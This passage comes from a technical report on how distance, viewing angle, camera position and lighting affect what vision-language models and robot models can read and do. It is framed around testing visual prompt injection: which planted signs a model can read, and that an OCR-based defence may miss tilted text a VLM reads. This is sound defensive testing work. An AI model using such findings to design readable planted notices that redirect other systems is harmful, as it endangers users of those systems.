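Differences in image quality explain part of the gap between 5 and 20 pixels. The eye charts had sharp edges and full contrast, while the videos had the motion blur, poor focus, glare and compression described earlier.

The measurements also differ in ways unrelated to the camera. The 20-pixel figure is an average over all the text on an object. A cereal box with an average text height of 20 pixels may have a brand name 60 pixels tall and a list of ingredients 8 pixels tall. The model loses points on the ingredients while still reading the name correctly. The images also contained about 77 words each, so there were many words the model could leave out.

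The text heights in later frames are also estimates. Tang and Shin measured the text in the first frame and scaled that height by how much the object had shrunk in the image, without checking the result against the later frames. When an object turned or moved partly out of view, the reference transcription could include words that the frame no longer showed, which would make a model's reading look worse than it was. Predictable phrases on packaging could make it look better, because a model can complete them from a few legible letters.

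Both figures mark roughly where accuracy starts to drop, not a strict limit on readable size. A model therefore still reads most large, simple text in a video at 18 pixels.

### Which threshold to plan with

Twenty pixels is the safer starting point for claiming that a system will reliably read signs in ordinary use. To claim that a notice is too small to affect the model, the tester should assume the model can read text at 5 pixels or less, since a camera can catch one sharp frame among many blurred ones.

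In the Claude example, 5 cm letters measure 20 pixels at 4 m and 5 pixels at 16 m. Within 4 m, a failure to read the letters suggests a problem with the photo, such as blur or glare. Beyond 16 m, the model is unlikely to read them, although the 10% distance may be much farther. Between 4 m and 16 m, the only way to find out whether the model can read the letters is to test it with the actual camera.

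At 5 m, the same letters are already close to the smallest GPT-4o can read on clean charts. GPT-6.1 Sol can read letters as small as 4 to 6 pixels, so under ideal conditions it could read these at 24 to 36 m if the camera can resolve them.

Both planning figures need adjusting for how the product handles images. Tang and Shin's models received a cropped object and answered in a single pass, without zooming in. A single pass suits glasses that must start speaking within a second. A model that has to find the text in a whole street scene may do worse, partly because the service may shrink the photo. A model that can zoom in and look again does better, but Tang and Shin report that this takes one to seven minutes per image.

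Frames from the same video have the same text, lighting and camera, so they are not independent. Treating them as independent made the study's standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7, which was enough to make a chance difference look significant. Repeated photos of one sign have the same problem, so adding more signs and places will improve a test more than taking extra photos of the same sign.

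### Why ReadBench found that resolution hardly mattered

Clavié and Brand (2025), in *ReadBench*, turned text from standard question sets into images and concluded that lower resolution did not hurt reading. Their test never used text small enough for this conclusion to contradict the results above.

They varied the resolution for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 12-point Arial at 72 to 300 pixels per inch. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so the type size ranged from 12 to 50 pixels. Arial's capitals are about 72% of the type size, so they were roughly 9 to 36 pixels tall. The text was clean and computer-drawn, and even the smallest capitals were above the limit of about 5 to 7 pixels that Tang and Shin found for most models. Raising the resolution therefore had little room to improve the model's reading.

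The amount of text mattered far more. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 2 points lower when it read one page of text from images than when the text was typed, and 27 points lower with two to three pages.

*VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on pages from real documents, at resolutions extending below ReadBench's range. At 144 pixels per inch, the model answered questions about the text as accurately from the page image as from its own transcript of the page. At 48 pixels per inch, where 12-point capitals are less than 6 pixels tall, its answers were 26 points less accurate from the image than from its transcript.

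### Recognising text and using it

Shi's result also shows that a transcription test can overestimate how far away a sign is useful. In another experiment, Shi drew passages in letters about 6 pixels tall, then enlarged the images without adding any detail. At a height of 15 pixels, Qwen3-VL-8B could transcribe the words needed for 86% of the questions. But it answered only 64% correctly when it looked at the image, against 79% when it worked from its own transcript. Its answers from the image caught up only at 24 pixels. (These heights are not readable sizes, because the enlarged letters were blurrier than letters drawn at full size.)

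Most of the wrong answers named something else in the same passage, so the model had seen the right words but picked others. The gap was only 4 points for GPT-6.1, and Gemini 4 had none. Models that reason in words before answering tend to quote the text as they go, which Shi found largely removes the gap. When Shi made two such models skip their reasoning, the gap returned.

*The Last Visible Pixel* by Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) reports a similar split for small letters and shapes. In images 448 pixels wide, recognition levelled off once the objects reached about 12 pixels, but counting and ordering them remained difficult at larger sizes.

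For each photo, a tester should ask the model what the sign says and, in a separate conversation, ask a practical question that the sign answers. The test should use the same reasoning setting as the product, because turning reasoning off to save money could make the model fail to use a sign at a distance where the product would use it correctly.

### What models say when the detail is gone

An assistant should say when it cannot read a sign, and the models nearly always did so with the random codes. Vohra and Xu found that no model correctly read a code less than half the readable size, and that few claimed to.

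Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol reported high confidence on 98% of these codes, but in every such answer the model was confident that it could not read the code. The confidence question nearly led to the opposite conclusion, that the models were bluffing. A test should ask for confidence in the transcription, or score confidence only when the model gives a transcription.

Models more often guessed instead of answering that they couldn't tell when the questions were about real photos. Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos, including street scenes and aerial images. One option was that the image did not show enough detail to tell. They then picked out the questions that a model got wrong from the whole photo but right from enlarged sections of it. In most of these cases, the detail had probably been lost in the whole photo, although some were due to chance.

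Claude and Gemini responded that they could not tell in about half of these cases. Gemini gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 70 or more in 43% to 48% of the cases, while Claude did so in only 5% to 9%. Vohra and Xu suspect that Gemini gave confident wrong answers here but not on the codes because multiple choice always offers a plausible guess, while a code must be exactly right. Everyday questions to smart glasses, such as whether a shop is open, are closer to multiple choice than to reading a code.

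A third response is to return nothing, which Tang and Shin told the models to do if no text was legible. On frames with text of 20 pixels or less, GPT-5 returned nothing 14.5% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 7.4%. When GPT-5 did answer, only 6% of its words were not in the reference text, compared with 21% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A few of the Qwen model's answers repeated the same text up to the length limit. In an attack test, blank and repeating answers need their own category, because neither shows that the model read the notice and resisted it.

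### Tiles and zooming

Cutting a photo into tiles before sending it to a model recovers much of the detail that shrinking removes. Vohra and Xu sent an overview of each photo together with four or nine overlapping tiles from the original. They also tried a two-step zoom, in which they asked the model which part of the photo it needed, then sent it a crop of that part from the original along with the overview. The table gives the percentage of the 601 questions that each model answered correctly.

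| Model | Whole photo | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

Tiles added 11 to 15 points for Claude and Gemini. The larger gains for the OpenAI models came mostly from photos that the default setting had rejected entirely. On most models, the two-step zoom did about as well as tiles while using about 40% as many image tokens.

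Lost pixels explain only part of the gain from tiles. Claude received 304 of the photos at full size, and tiles still raised accuracy on them by 12 points for Haiku and 5 for Sonnet. Tiles also helped on a set of questions where the typical object was 36 pixels across, far above the size at which text becomes readable. Vohra and Xu had hoped to use the size of a detail to predict which photos needed tiles, but a 16-pixel cutoff missed most of the gain for Claude and Gemini. Sending Claude the whole photo first, then tiles only if the reply was unsure, worked much better and came within 1.4 points of tiling every photo.

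Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) distinguish two causes of missed objects in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*. An object may cover too few tokens, or a single request may contain too much to search and report. Splitting an image can help with both, but only if objects reach the model at least as large as they would in the whole image. Some software resizes every section to a standard size, which can shrink objects. On one drawing, this reduced the share of symbols that GPT-5.4 found from 100% to 75%. Sections should also overlap by at least the width of the object, because a cut through a sign may leave neither half readable. Without overlap, a two-by-two split cut through 9% to 19% of the objects in the paper's images.

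Once the service has shrunk an image, enlarging it cannot restore the lost detail, but a crop from the original can. Enlarging may still help a model use the detail that remains, as Shi's experiment with 6-pixel letters showed.

If a product zooms in two steps, what it can read also depends on which region the model selects, so the tester should save that region along with the answer.

### Guessing from the scene

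As letters get smaller or blurrier, models rely more on what they expect to see. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, measured this with 781 computer-generated scenes in which a sign contained a misspelled word and the surroundings suggested the correct spelling. A sign beside a dolphin might read "dolphiin". They put a red box around the word and asked 15 models to return exactly the text inside it.

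Every model sometimes returned the normal spelling instead, even when the words were clear. The rate for clear words ranged from 8% for a Gemini 3.1 Flash model to 59% for InternVL3-38B. Moderate blur raised the rate for every model, for example from 19% to 40% for GPT-5.5. With strong blur, the four models tested at that level replaced 43% to 61% of the words.

To find out how much the scene contributed, Cheng and colleagues covered everything outside the box in grey, leaving the word unchanged. GPT-5.2's correction rate fell from 30% to 11% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 12% to 3%. They also placed identical patches of text in two different scenes. Across 11 models, the average rate was 11% in scenes that suggested the normal word and 7% in scenes where the text looked like an identifier to copy exactly. Removing the scene did not always lower the rate, however, as two of the Qwen models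 corrected words in this second set of images more often against plain grey than in either scene.

Reasoning did not reliably help with exact transcription either. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 38% of the words, while the ordinary version corrected 19%. In one case, the reasoning version's output included the printed letters "uher" and expressed doubt about them, then gave "usher" as the answer. Reasoning can therefore help a model use a sign, as Shi found, but make it less likely to copy an odd spelling exactly.

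These rates come from images designed to provoke the error, so they do not measure how often it happens on real streets. Cheng and colleagues also did not check that people could still read the blurred words, and some may have been impossible to recover. The pattern still matters for distance tests, because a model may appear to read a familiar sign from far away when it has recognised the sign's shape, colour or location. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025), Qwen models recognised traffic signs in simulated scenes almost equally well at distances up to 30 m. That is useful for driving, but it does not show that they could read unfamiliar text of the same size at 30 m.

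A good test includes random codes and ordinary signs at the same letter height. If the model gets the ordinary signs right from farther away, the extra distance is an estimate of how much it gains from guessing. The test also includes a few signs with harmless wording that doesn't fit the location, such as an unexpected room number, to check how often those guesses are wrong.

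## Measuring the effect of viewing angle and camera position

Researchers use words such as "viewpoint" and "skew" for three different changes. A surface can slant away from the camera, which compresses the text on it. Text can rotate within the image, like a page lying sideways, without changing size. The camera can also move around a scene, which changes where objects appear and which ones hide others. A model may handle rotation well but slant poorly, so a test that mixes the three changes can't show which one caused a failure.

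### Varying one thing at a time

To vary slant alone, the tester turns the sign about a vertical line through its centre and leaves the camera where it is. The distance to the centre and the cap height in pixels then stay the same. The letters still get narrower, by the cosine of the angle, and no camera position can keep both height and width fixed. A comparison photo shows how much the lost width matters. For a sign at 60 degrees, the tester takes a head-on photo from the same distance and squeezes it to half its width on a computer. If the model reads both photos equally badly, the lost width explains the failure. If it reads the squeezed photo much better, glare, uneven focus or the difference in size between near and far letters must account for the rest. (Squeezing a photo also averages out some noise, so a small difference proves little.)

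Turning a sign changes the light that falls on it, so the tester should measure the light again at each angle. Moving the camera in an arc around a fixed sign keeps the light on the sign constant but changes the background. With either method, the tester should check for reflections at every angle.

To test in-plane rotation, the tester can turn the sheet on the wall, which keeps the letters the same size in pixels. Rolling the camera rotates the letters in the same way but also tilts the surroundings, which removes a clue about which way is up. Rotating a finished photo on a computer can accidentally change the size of the letters. A 4000 × 3000 photo turned by 45 degrees needs a canvas of about 4950 × 4950 pixels to keep its corners. This larger image must shrink more to fit Claude's token limit, so the letters end up about 30% smaller than in the upright photo. A tester who overlooked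 this could mistake the effect of shrinking for an effect of rotation.

To test camera movement, testers should move the camera in a circle around the target, keeping it pointed at the target. The target then stays at the same distance, although nearer and farther objects still change size in the image. If the target is a flat sign, testers have to turn it to face the camera at each stop, because otherwise it also looks slanted.

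### Reading tilted pages

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, measured how much a model's reading suffers when people photograph documents by hand. They printed all 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench, a standard test of document transcription, and recaptured each page under five conditions:

- Scanning, which included some slanted, stapled and bound pages.
- Warping, with folded, rolled or crumpled paper.
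- Photographing the page on a screen.
- Difficult lighting, such as low light, shadows, coloured light and flash.
- Skew, with the page at an angle to the camera.

Phones from Apple, Xiaomi and OPPO took all the pictures except the scans. Every version of a page has the same correct transcription, so differences in a model's scores between conditions come from how the page was captured. Each score below is the average of the model's results on text, tables and formulas, and 100 is perfect.

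| Model | Scan | Warping | Screen | Lighting | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 89.4 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 75.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.7 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| PaddleOCR-VL (first version) | 92.1 | 86.0 | 82.5 | 89.6 | 77.5 |
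| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.6 | 66.5 | 71.7 | 76.0 | 61.3 |
| Marker | 70.3 | 59.0 | 63.7 | 66.3 | 41.3 |
| PP-StructureV3 | 84.7 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 73.4 | 38.0 |

Skew harmed the conventional tools, Marker and PP-StructureV3, and several small models built for documents the most. It hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro. A defence that relies on a conventional OCR program could therefore miss text on a tilted sheet that the VLM it protects reads easily.

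Cui and colleagues attribute the losses to "line compression". In a steeply tilted photo, parallel lines of text seem to converge or overlap, and software built for level lines puts the text in the wrong order. This partly fits the results for PP-StructureV3, whose reading-order error rose from 0.09 on scans to 0.42 on skewed pages, where 0 is perfect. But its error on the text itself rose further, from 0.09 to 0.56, so it probably lost or misread many words too.

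The loss seems fixable. The first PaddleOCR-VL scored 15 points lower on skewed pages than on scans, while versions 1.5 and 1.6, which are no larger, scored only 2 points lower. Cui and colleagues suggest that a specialised design and varied training images matter more than size. They work on the team that builds the PaddleOCR models, which lead their ranking, but this conflict of interest matters less for how other companies' models compare across conditions.

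The benchmark can't show the angle at which a model stops being able to read text, because its skew set combines slant in both directions with in-plane rotation, has one score for all of them, and gives no angles in degrees. The researchers also retook photos with unreadable text, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The text was also fairly large. If an A4 page fills a 12-megapixel photo, 10-point capitals are about 34 pixels tall, so they can lose half their width and still be legible. Letters on a sign across the street cover far fewer pixels, so they can lose less of their width before they become illegible.

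### Telling which way a letter points

In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested quarter turns with a chart that opticians use for people who can't read Roman letters. It shows only the letter E, pointing right, left, up or down, and the viewer says which way each one points. They used four charts on which all 61 letters pointed the same way, two with mixed directions and one with ordinary letters as a control. They gave these to Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through the companies' chat apps, in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode, and collected 50,420 judgements.

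In fast mode, GPT was right 97% of the time, Claude 76%, Grok 64% and Gemini 43%. Reasoning raised Grok's accuracy to 97% and Gemini's to 64%, but barely improved Claude's and slightly lowered GPT's.

In each combination of model and mode, a single wrong direction made up 53% to 80% of the errors. In fast mode, Claude got every letter right on the chart of downward-pointing Es and every letter wrong on the upward-pointing chart, where it nearly always answered "down". Gemini and Grok tended to answer "right", the direction of a normal E. An average over all directions would hide this pattern, so a rotation test needs a separate score for each direction.

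Checking whether a model agrees with itself would not have caught the problem, because in fast mode the models gave all 61 letters on a single-direction chart the same answer in at least 96% of trials, whether or not it was correct. The 50,420 judgements are not independent, much like frames from the same video. There were only seven charts, and once a model has called one E "down", the next 60 judgements add almost no information. The study's margins of error, at most about one or two percentage points, ignore this and are therefore too narrow.

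Results also depended on whether the researchers used Claude through its API or its chat app. With a prompt that explained how to work out the direction, Claude scored 98.6% through the API but only 72% to 74% in the app. Nearly all of that gap came from the upward-pointing chart. Without the explanation, Claude did better in the app, scoring 80% to 83% compared with 50% through the API. The researchers did not always record the model version, and the API and app may have used different versions. Testers should use the same interface and prompt as the product they are evaluating.

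These results give limited support to Ling and colleagues' suggestion that attacks failed on tilted text because models read it poorly. Naming a letter's direction is a different task from reading a word, and a model might read "STOP" sideways without being able to say which way the word was turned. Random codes at a fixed cap height, rotated in steps of perhaps 15 degrees, would test reading directly. Arrows need a separate test, because a model that confuses up with down on an eye chart may do the same with the arrow on an exit sign. Wasif and colleagues did not test arrows.

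### Answering from a second camera

In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recognise a familiar situation from a new camera position, using pictures from 240 recordings of robots handling objects. The model received key frames from a complete run of a task, each labelled with the percentage completed, and had to estimate how far the task had progressed in one more picture. That picture came from the same camera as the key frames in the same-view condition and from a different camera in the cross-view condition.

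The researchers used three measures. Score error is the gap between the estimated and the true progress, so 0 is perfect. Rank correlation measures how well a model's estimates put the pictures of one task in the right order, from about 0 for random guesses to 100 for a perfect order. A model whose estimates are always 10 points too high has a score error but a perfect rank correlation. The false rejection rate is the percentage of answerable pictures that the model labels unanswerable.

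| Model | Score error, same → cross view | Rank correlation, same → cross view | False rejections (%), same → cross view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 → 20.5 | 89.4 → 89.4 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.9 → 21.9 | 88.3 → 77.8 | 0.0 → 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.8 → 30.9 | 83.9 → 50.7 | 0.4 → 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 21.4 → 45.7 | 72.9 → 29.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 27.6 → 38.1 | 74.8 → 49.7 | 0.5 → 51.3 |
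| ProgressLM-3B | 10.3 → 15.2 | 93.5 → 88.8 | 0.1 → 11.7 |

GPT-5's estimates became less exact, but it ordered the pictures as well as before. The two Qwen2.5 models ordered them much less well, and InternVL3.5-38B refused to answer half the time. ProgressLM-3B, a small Qwen2.5 model that the researchers trained for this task, had the smallest errors, though it rejected more pictures from the second camera.

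A model can do well in the same-view condition by finding the key frame that looks most like the new picture. That shortcut fails when the picture is taken from a different viewpoint, so the drop may reflect the loss of the shortcut more than a weakness in the model's vision. In support of this, prompting Qwen2.5-VL-32B to pick the closest step first and then compare the picture with it raised its cross-view rank correlation from 29 to 70 without any training, so the model could already extract much of the information it needed from the picture. But the same prompt lowered InternVL3.5-38B's rank correlation.

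A useful control would be to take both the key frames and the new picture from the second camera. If the model did well, the second view would be clear enough and the difficulty would lie in connecting the two views. Zhang and colleagues also compared only "same camera" with "different camera", so their results don't show how much performance drops as the angle between the cameras grows.

### Acting from a moved camera

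A robot can miss an object if it is even slightly wrong about where the object is. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten versions of vision-language-action models (VLAs) with publicly available weights on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. They changed one of seven things at a time: the camera, the lighting, the robot's starting pose, the layout of objects, the background, the image noise or the wording of the instruction.

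The camera changes applied only to the fixed camera that watches the scene, not to the wrist camera that some robots have. The researchers moved the fixed camera back to as much as twice its original distance, shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. For lighting, they varied the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights and whether objects cast shadows. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

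| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all task sets | 97.6 | 57.9 | 91.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 87.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 31.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 29.4 |
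| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 |

Under the camera changes, UniVLA, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera fell from above 90% task completion to below 30%. The other three models that started above 90% still completed 58% to 60% of the tasks, so the fall from 95% to below 30% described in the paper's summary applies to only half of the six. The lighting changes lowered the same six models' completion rates by 6 to 36 points.

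The wrist camera explains part of the difference. Removing it from OpenVLA-OFT lowered success from 60% to 17% with a moved camera and from 86% to 68% with changed lighting. When the researchers blacked out the fixed camera, three models with a wrist camera still completed 43% to 67% of the tasks. But π0 also has a wrist camera, and it failed in most of the moved-camera tests.

The simulated lighting lacked the noise and motion blur that a real camera produces in low light, so these results don't cover dim rooms. The separate image noise test did include blur, and UniVLA fell to 25% on it.

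The camera score has the same weakness as the skew score for documents, because it averages over changes in distance, position and direction. A robot could miss just because objects look smaller in the more distant views. Orbiting the camera at a constant distance would avoid this problem.

Attack tests need a separate no-attack baseline for each camera position. With the camera in the new positions, π0 failed 84% of its tasks without any attack, so counting every failure as a successful attack would make even an adversarial sign that the robot ignored look highly effective.

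### Repairs that leave the robot's skills alone

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, found a similar pattern in π0.5, the successor to π0. It completed 96.2% of tasks under changed lighting but only 48.5% from new camera positions. They argue that the problem is its spatial representation, the numbers its vision encoder produces to describe where things are. On this view, the part of the model that plans movements still works but receives a distorted description.

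To test the idea, they froze the whole model and added a tiny adapter between the two parts. The encoder describes each patch of the image with a list of 2,048 numbers, $F$. The adapter rescales and shifts each number:

$$\hat{F} = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are also lists of 2,048 numbers, and $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. The same correction applies to every patch of every image, so the adapter has only 4,096 adjustable numbers. It raised the success rate at new camera positions from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger correction inside the encoder, with 4.7 million adjustable numbers, reached 90.8%, and conventional fine-tuning, with 467 million, reached 90.3%.

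A correction this small could hardly have taught the robot new movements, so the result is good evidence that the movement planner still worked. But the adapter's training used one human demonstration of each task from the new camera position. Li and colleagues therefore showed that the model can adjust to a new camera position known in advance, which is easier than coping with a camera that somebody has just knocked out of place.

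*AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) needed no new demonstrations. It used a second model to redraw each camera image as it would look from the training camera position, then passed the result to an unchanged π0.5. The following figures are success rates for small, medium and large shifts of the fixed camera, with the largest reaching 15 cm and 60 degrees.

| Input to π0.5 | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
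|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image from the moved camera | 92.4 | 72.2 | 45.0 | 69.9 |
| Redrawn image | 96.4 | 94.8 | 92.5 | 94.5 |

The same model averaged 69.9% here and 48.5% in the adapter study because the two teams chose different camera positions, so an average over viewpoints is hard to interpret without a list of the viewpoints used.

Success depended heavily on the quality of the redrawing. On the longest tasks, π0.5 succeeded 49% of the time with the unaltered images. Stretching the image as if the scene were flat lowered this to 32%, while the full method raised it to 89%. The method needs the exact positions of the old and new cameras, and it can fail when something hides a large part of the scene. It also worked on a real arm, though with only ten trials per task. Without it, the arm usually reached the right area but failed to grasp or place the object precisely.

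A printed pattern photographed at 60 degrees may appear nearly head-on in the redrawn image that the robot's model receives, or may include details that the redrawing model added. The tester should save the redrawn image and record the pattern's angle in both the original and redrawn images.

*View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Sun, Weng and colleagues, 2025) changes the training of ETPNav, a model that follows written directions to move a robot through buildings. The study varied the camera's height by up to half a metre and its angle by up to 30 degrees. The method shows the model the same place from the normal and the altered camera and trains it to describe both views similarly. It also trains the part of the model that proposes where to go next, so that its proposals from the altered view match those a frozen copy makes from the normal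 view.

In simulated buildings that were new to the model, varying the camera position cut its success rate from 57% to 47%. The new training raised the rate back to 55% and did not lower it from the normal camera position. Simply retraining the model on varied views raised it only to 50%. The new training also reduced the standard deviation of the success rate across 81 camera positions from 10.5 points to 3.7. A real robot completed 23 of 50 runs with the new training and 12 of 50 without it. This is encouraging, but the runs covered only two rooms and ten instructions.

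### Weak vision or one familiar camera

A robot that fails from a new angle may be unable to make out the scene, or it may see the scene well enough but have learned movements that only fit the pictures from its training camera. Most of the evidence on robot arms points to the second fault, which is overfitting.

The redrawing results are the strongest evidence. The redrawing model had only the current camera images to work with, yet from those images it produced a view that let π0.5 work almost normally. The images must therefore have contained most of what the robot needed. (The wrist camera, which stayed in place, may have supplied some of it.)

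Fei and colleagues found other signs of memorised behaviour. Several models failed far more often when the target object was in a new place, although extra objects on the table barely affected them. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the models tended to reach for the original object, and success fell almost to zero.

Fei and colleagues also retrained one OpenVLA-OFT model on more than 20,000 simulated runs with varied cameras, lighting and backgrounds. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%. The training angles differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees, so this shows that the model can work from those positions, but not that it learned to handle any position. The training runs did not vary the robot's starting pose, and when the test changed that pose, the success rate rose only from 22%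 to 30%. Similarly, when Heo and colleagues trained π0.5 on varied views of a single task, its success from new views fell on the other nine tasks.

These results don't rule out weak vision in other systems. The models in the eye chart test had no single training camera to overfit to, and some still confused up with down. In the navigation study, ETPNav's success rate with Stretch RE-1, a robot whose camera placement differs from the standard one, rose from 23% to only 44% after the special training. The camera may see less of the route from some positions.

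The distinction matters for security because overfitting protects a robot only by accident. An update as small as the 4,096-number adapter could restore both the robot's abilities and its vulnerability, but it could not help the robot read a sign that takes up too few pixels in the image.

To tell the two causes apart, a tester can train two copies of a model on the same demonstrations, one with images from camera A and one with images from camera B, and test both from B. If the copy trained on B succeeds and the copy trained on A fails, the view from B is good enough and the copy trained on A has overfitted to that camera. If both fail, either the view lacks information or the vision encoder can't extract it. The tester can then freeze the encoder and train a small separate model to estimate each object's position from the encoder's output for B. If this model locates objects accurately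 in new scenes, the encoder has kept the information and the fault is in a later part of the original model.

A third camera, C, can test whether a model trained on many views generalizes to new ones. It should be at least 20 or 30 degrees from every training camera, because a test camera only 5 degrees away mostly measures memorization of the nearby training view.

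## Measuring the effect of lighting

Lighting is harder to test than distance or angle because the camera adjusts to it. Doubling the distance to a sign halves the size of its letters in the image, whatever the camera. When the light is halved, the camera may keep the photo just as bright by exposing for longer or amplifying the signal, which makes the photo blurrier or noisier.

Suppose a pair of smart glasses takes a clean photo of a sign in an office at 500 lux, with an exposure of 1/100 of a second. A corridor at 5 lux has a hundredth of the light, and such a small camera usually can't widen its lens opening to compensate. It can expose for 1/10 of a second and amplify the signal ten times, but if the wearer is walking past the sign as in the earlier example, the smear grows from 8 pixels to 80, while the letters are 29 pixels tall. Or it can keep the short exposure and amplify the signal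 a hundred times, which makes the noise ten times as strong relative to the picture. Two cameras can therefore fail in the same corridor, one because of blur and the other because of noise.

Lighting also affects colour and shadow. A camera corrects for the colour of the light, but a single correction can't suit both a warm lamp and daylight from a window in the same photo. A shadow across a sign leaves part of it bright and part dark, and an exposure that suits one part may make the letters in the other unreadable.

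### Simulating a dark room

A digitally darkened daylight photo lacks the noise and blur of a photo taken in a dark room. The amount of darkening is also easy to get wrong, because stored pixel values are not proportional to light. Halving them is equivalent to removing about 78% of the light.

*DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) uses a more careful simulation. It has about 9,400 question-image pairs, made from 3,911 views of 52 indoor 3D scenes. The multiple-choice questions ask what kind of room it is, what the room is suitable for, whether an object is present, what colour it is and which object is closest.

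They made two dark versions of each image. For the noise-free version, they converted the pixel values to amounts of light, reduced the light and converted back:

$$x' = \left(2^{-\Delta}\,x^{2.2}\right)^{1/2.2}$$

Here $x$ is the stored pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\Delta$ is the reduction in light, measured in stops (each stop halves the light). To make the noisy version, they first estimated what the camera's sensor would have recorded. They then added photon noise, electronic noise, faint horizontal bands and rounding errors, and darkened the result. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of noise from that of darkness.

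The table lists the five levels and the highest pixel value the formula allows at each. Pixel values in an ordinary photo go up to 255.

| Level | Reduction in stops | Light remaining | Highest pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 1/4 | 136 |
| L2 | 4 | 1/16 | 72 |
| L3 | 6 | 1/64 | 39 |
| L4 | 7.5 | 1/181 | 24 |
| L5 | 9 | 1/512 | 15 |

If the original room was at 200 lux, L2 corresponds to about 12 lux and L5 to 0.4 lux, which is close to moonlight. Park and colleagues call the noise level-dependent, but the steps they describe give every level the photon noise of a scene with 100 to 300 times less light. An L1 image may therefore be much noisier than a real photo taken with a quarter of the light.

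The simulation was checked against real pairs of bright and dark photos from an indoor camera. Adding noise reduced a standard measure of the mismatch between the simulated and real noise patterns from 14.8 to 3.3. The simulation has no motion blur, so it represents a camera on a stand better than one on a walking person.

### What models get wrong in the dark

Every model in *DarkQA* became less accurate as the images got darker, and noise made the decline steeper. Scores of 30% to 35% at L4 and L5 are no better than guessing (33%). At L5, some models did worse than GPT-4 did with only the text of the question. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy throughout.

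The errors were systematic. At L5, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B missed 89% of present objects but wrongly reported only 5% of absent ones. It answered "black" to 88% of the colour questions, although black was correct for 15%. Each light level therefore needs its own test without an attack, as does each camera position.

In a separate test with open-ended questions, GPT-4o's score fell less than people's did as the light dimmed, and it was higher than theirs at L4. GPT-4o scored 75.0 in normal light, 72.4 at L2 and 66.8 at L4, while people scored 85.1, 74.2 and 50.7. A model receives pixel values, so it can use differences too faint for a person to notice on a screen. It may also be better at guessing. Either way, a notice that looks unreadable to the tester in a dark photo may still be readable to the model.

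Park and colleagues tested four programs that brighten dark photos and reduce noise, and found that the results depended on both the program and the level of darkness. DarkIR, for example, raised accuracy at the darkest levels, L4 and L5, but lowered it at L1 to L3. The researchers suspect that such programs suit particular degrees of darkness. When an image still contains most of its detail, the program can improve little, and its smoothing can remove detail the model needs.

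*Learning to See through Illumination Extremes with Event Streaming* (2026) compares the vectors an encoder produces for an image before and after a change in brightness. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the similarity was 0.99 after the mildest change and 0.66 after the most extreme. A correction step raised the 0.66 to 0.93 but lowered the 0.99 to 0.97. A product that enhances its images should probably do so only below a certain light level, and a tester should measure accuracy on both sides of that level.

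Night images are not always dark, so the label "night" is too vague for comparing results across benchmarks without a light level in lux. In *VLAN* (2026), a navigation benchmark, four of six open models had a higher success rate in night scenes than in daytime ones, while all six did worse at dusk than by day. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, succeeded in 39% of daytime, 42% of night and 33% of dusk cases. Street lamps and lit rooms may explain the night results, but differences between the routes could too. In *SynDORBench* (2026), by contrast, many models reached an F1 score of 0.8 by day, but none did at night.

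### Navigating under four light levels

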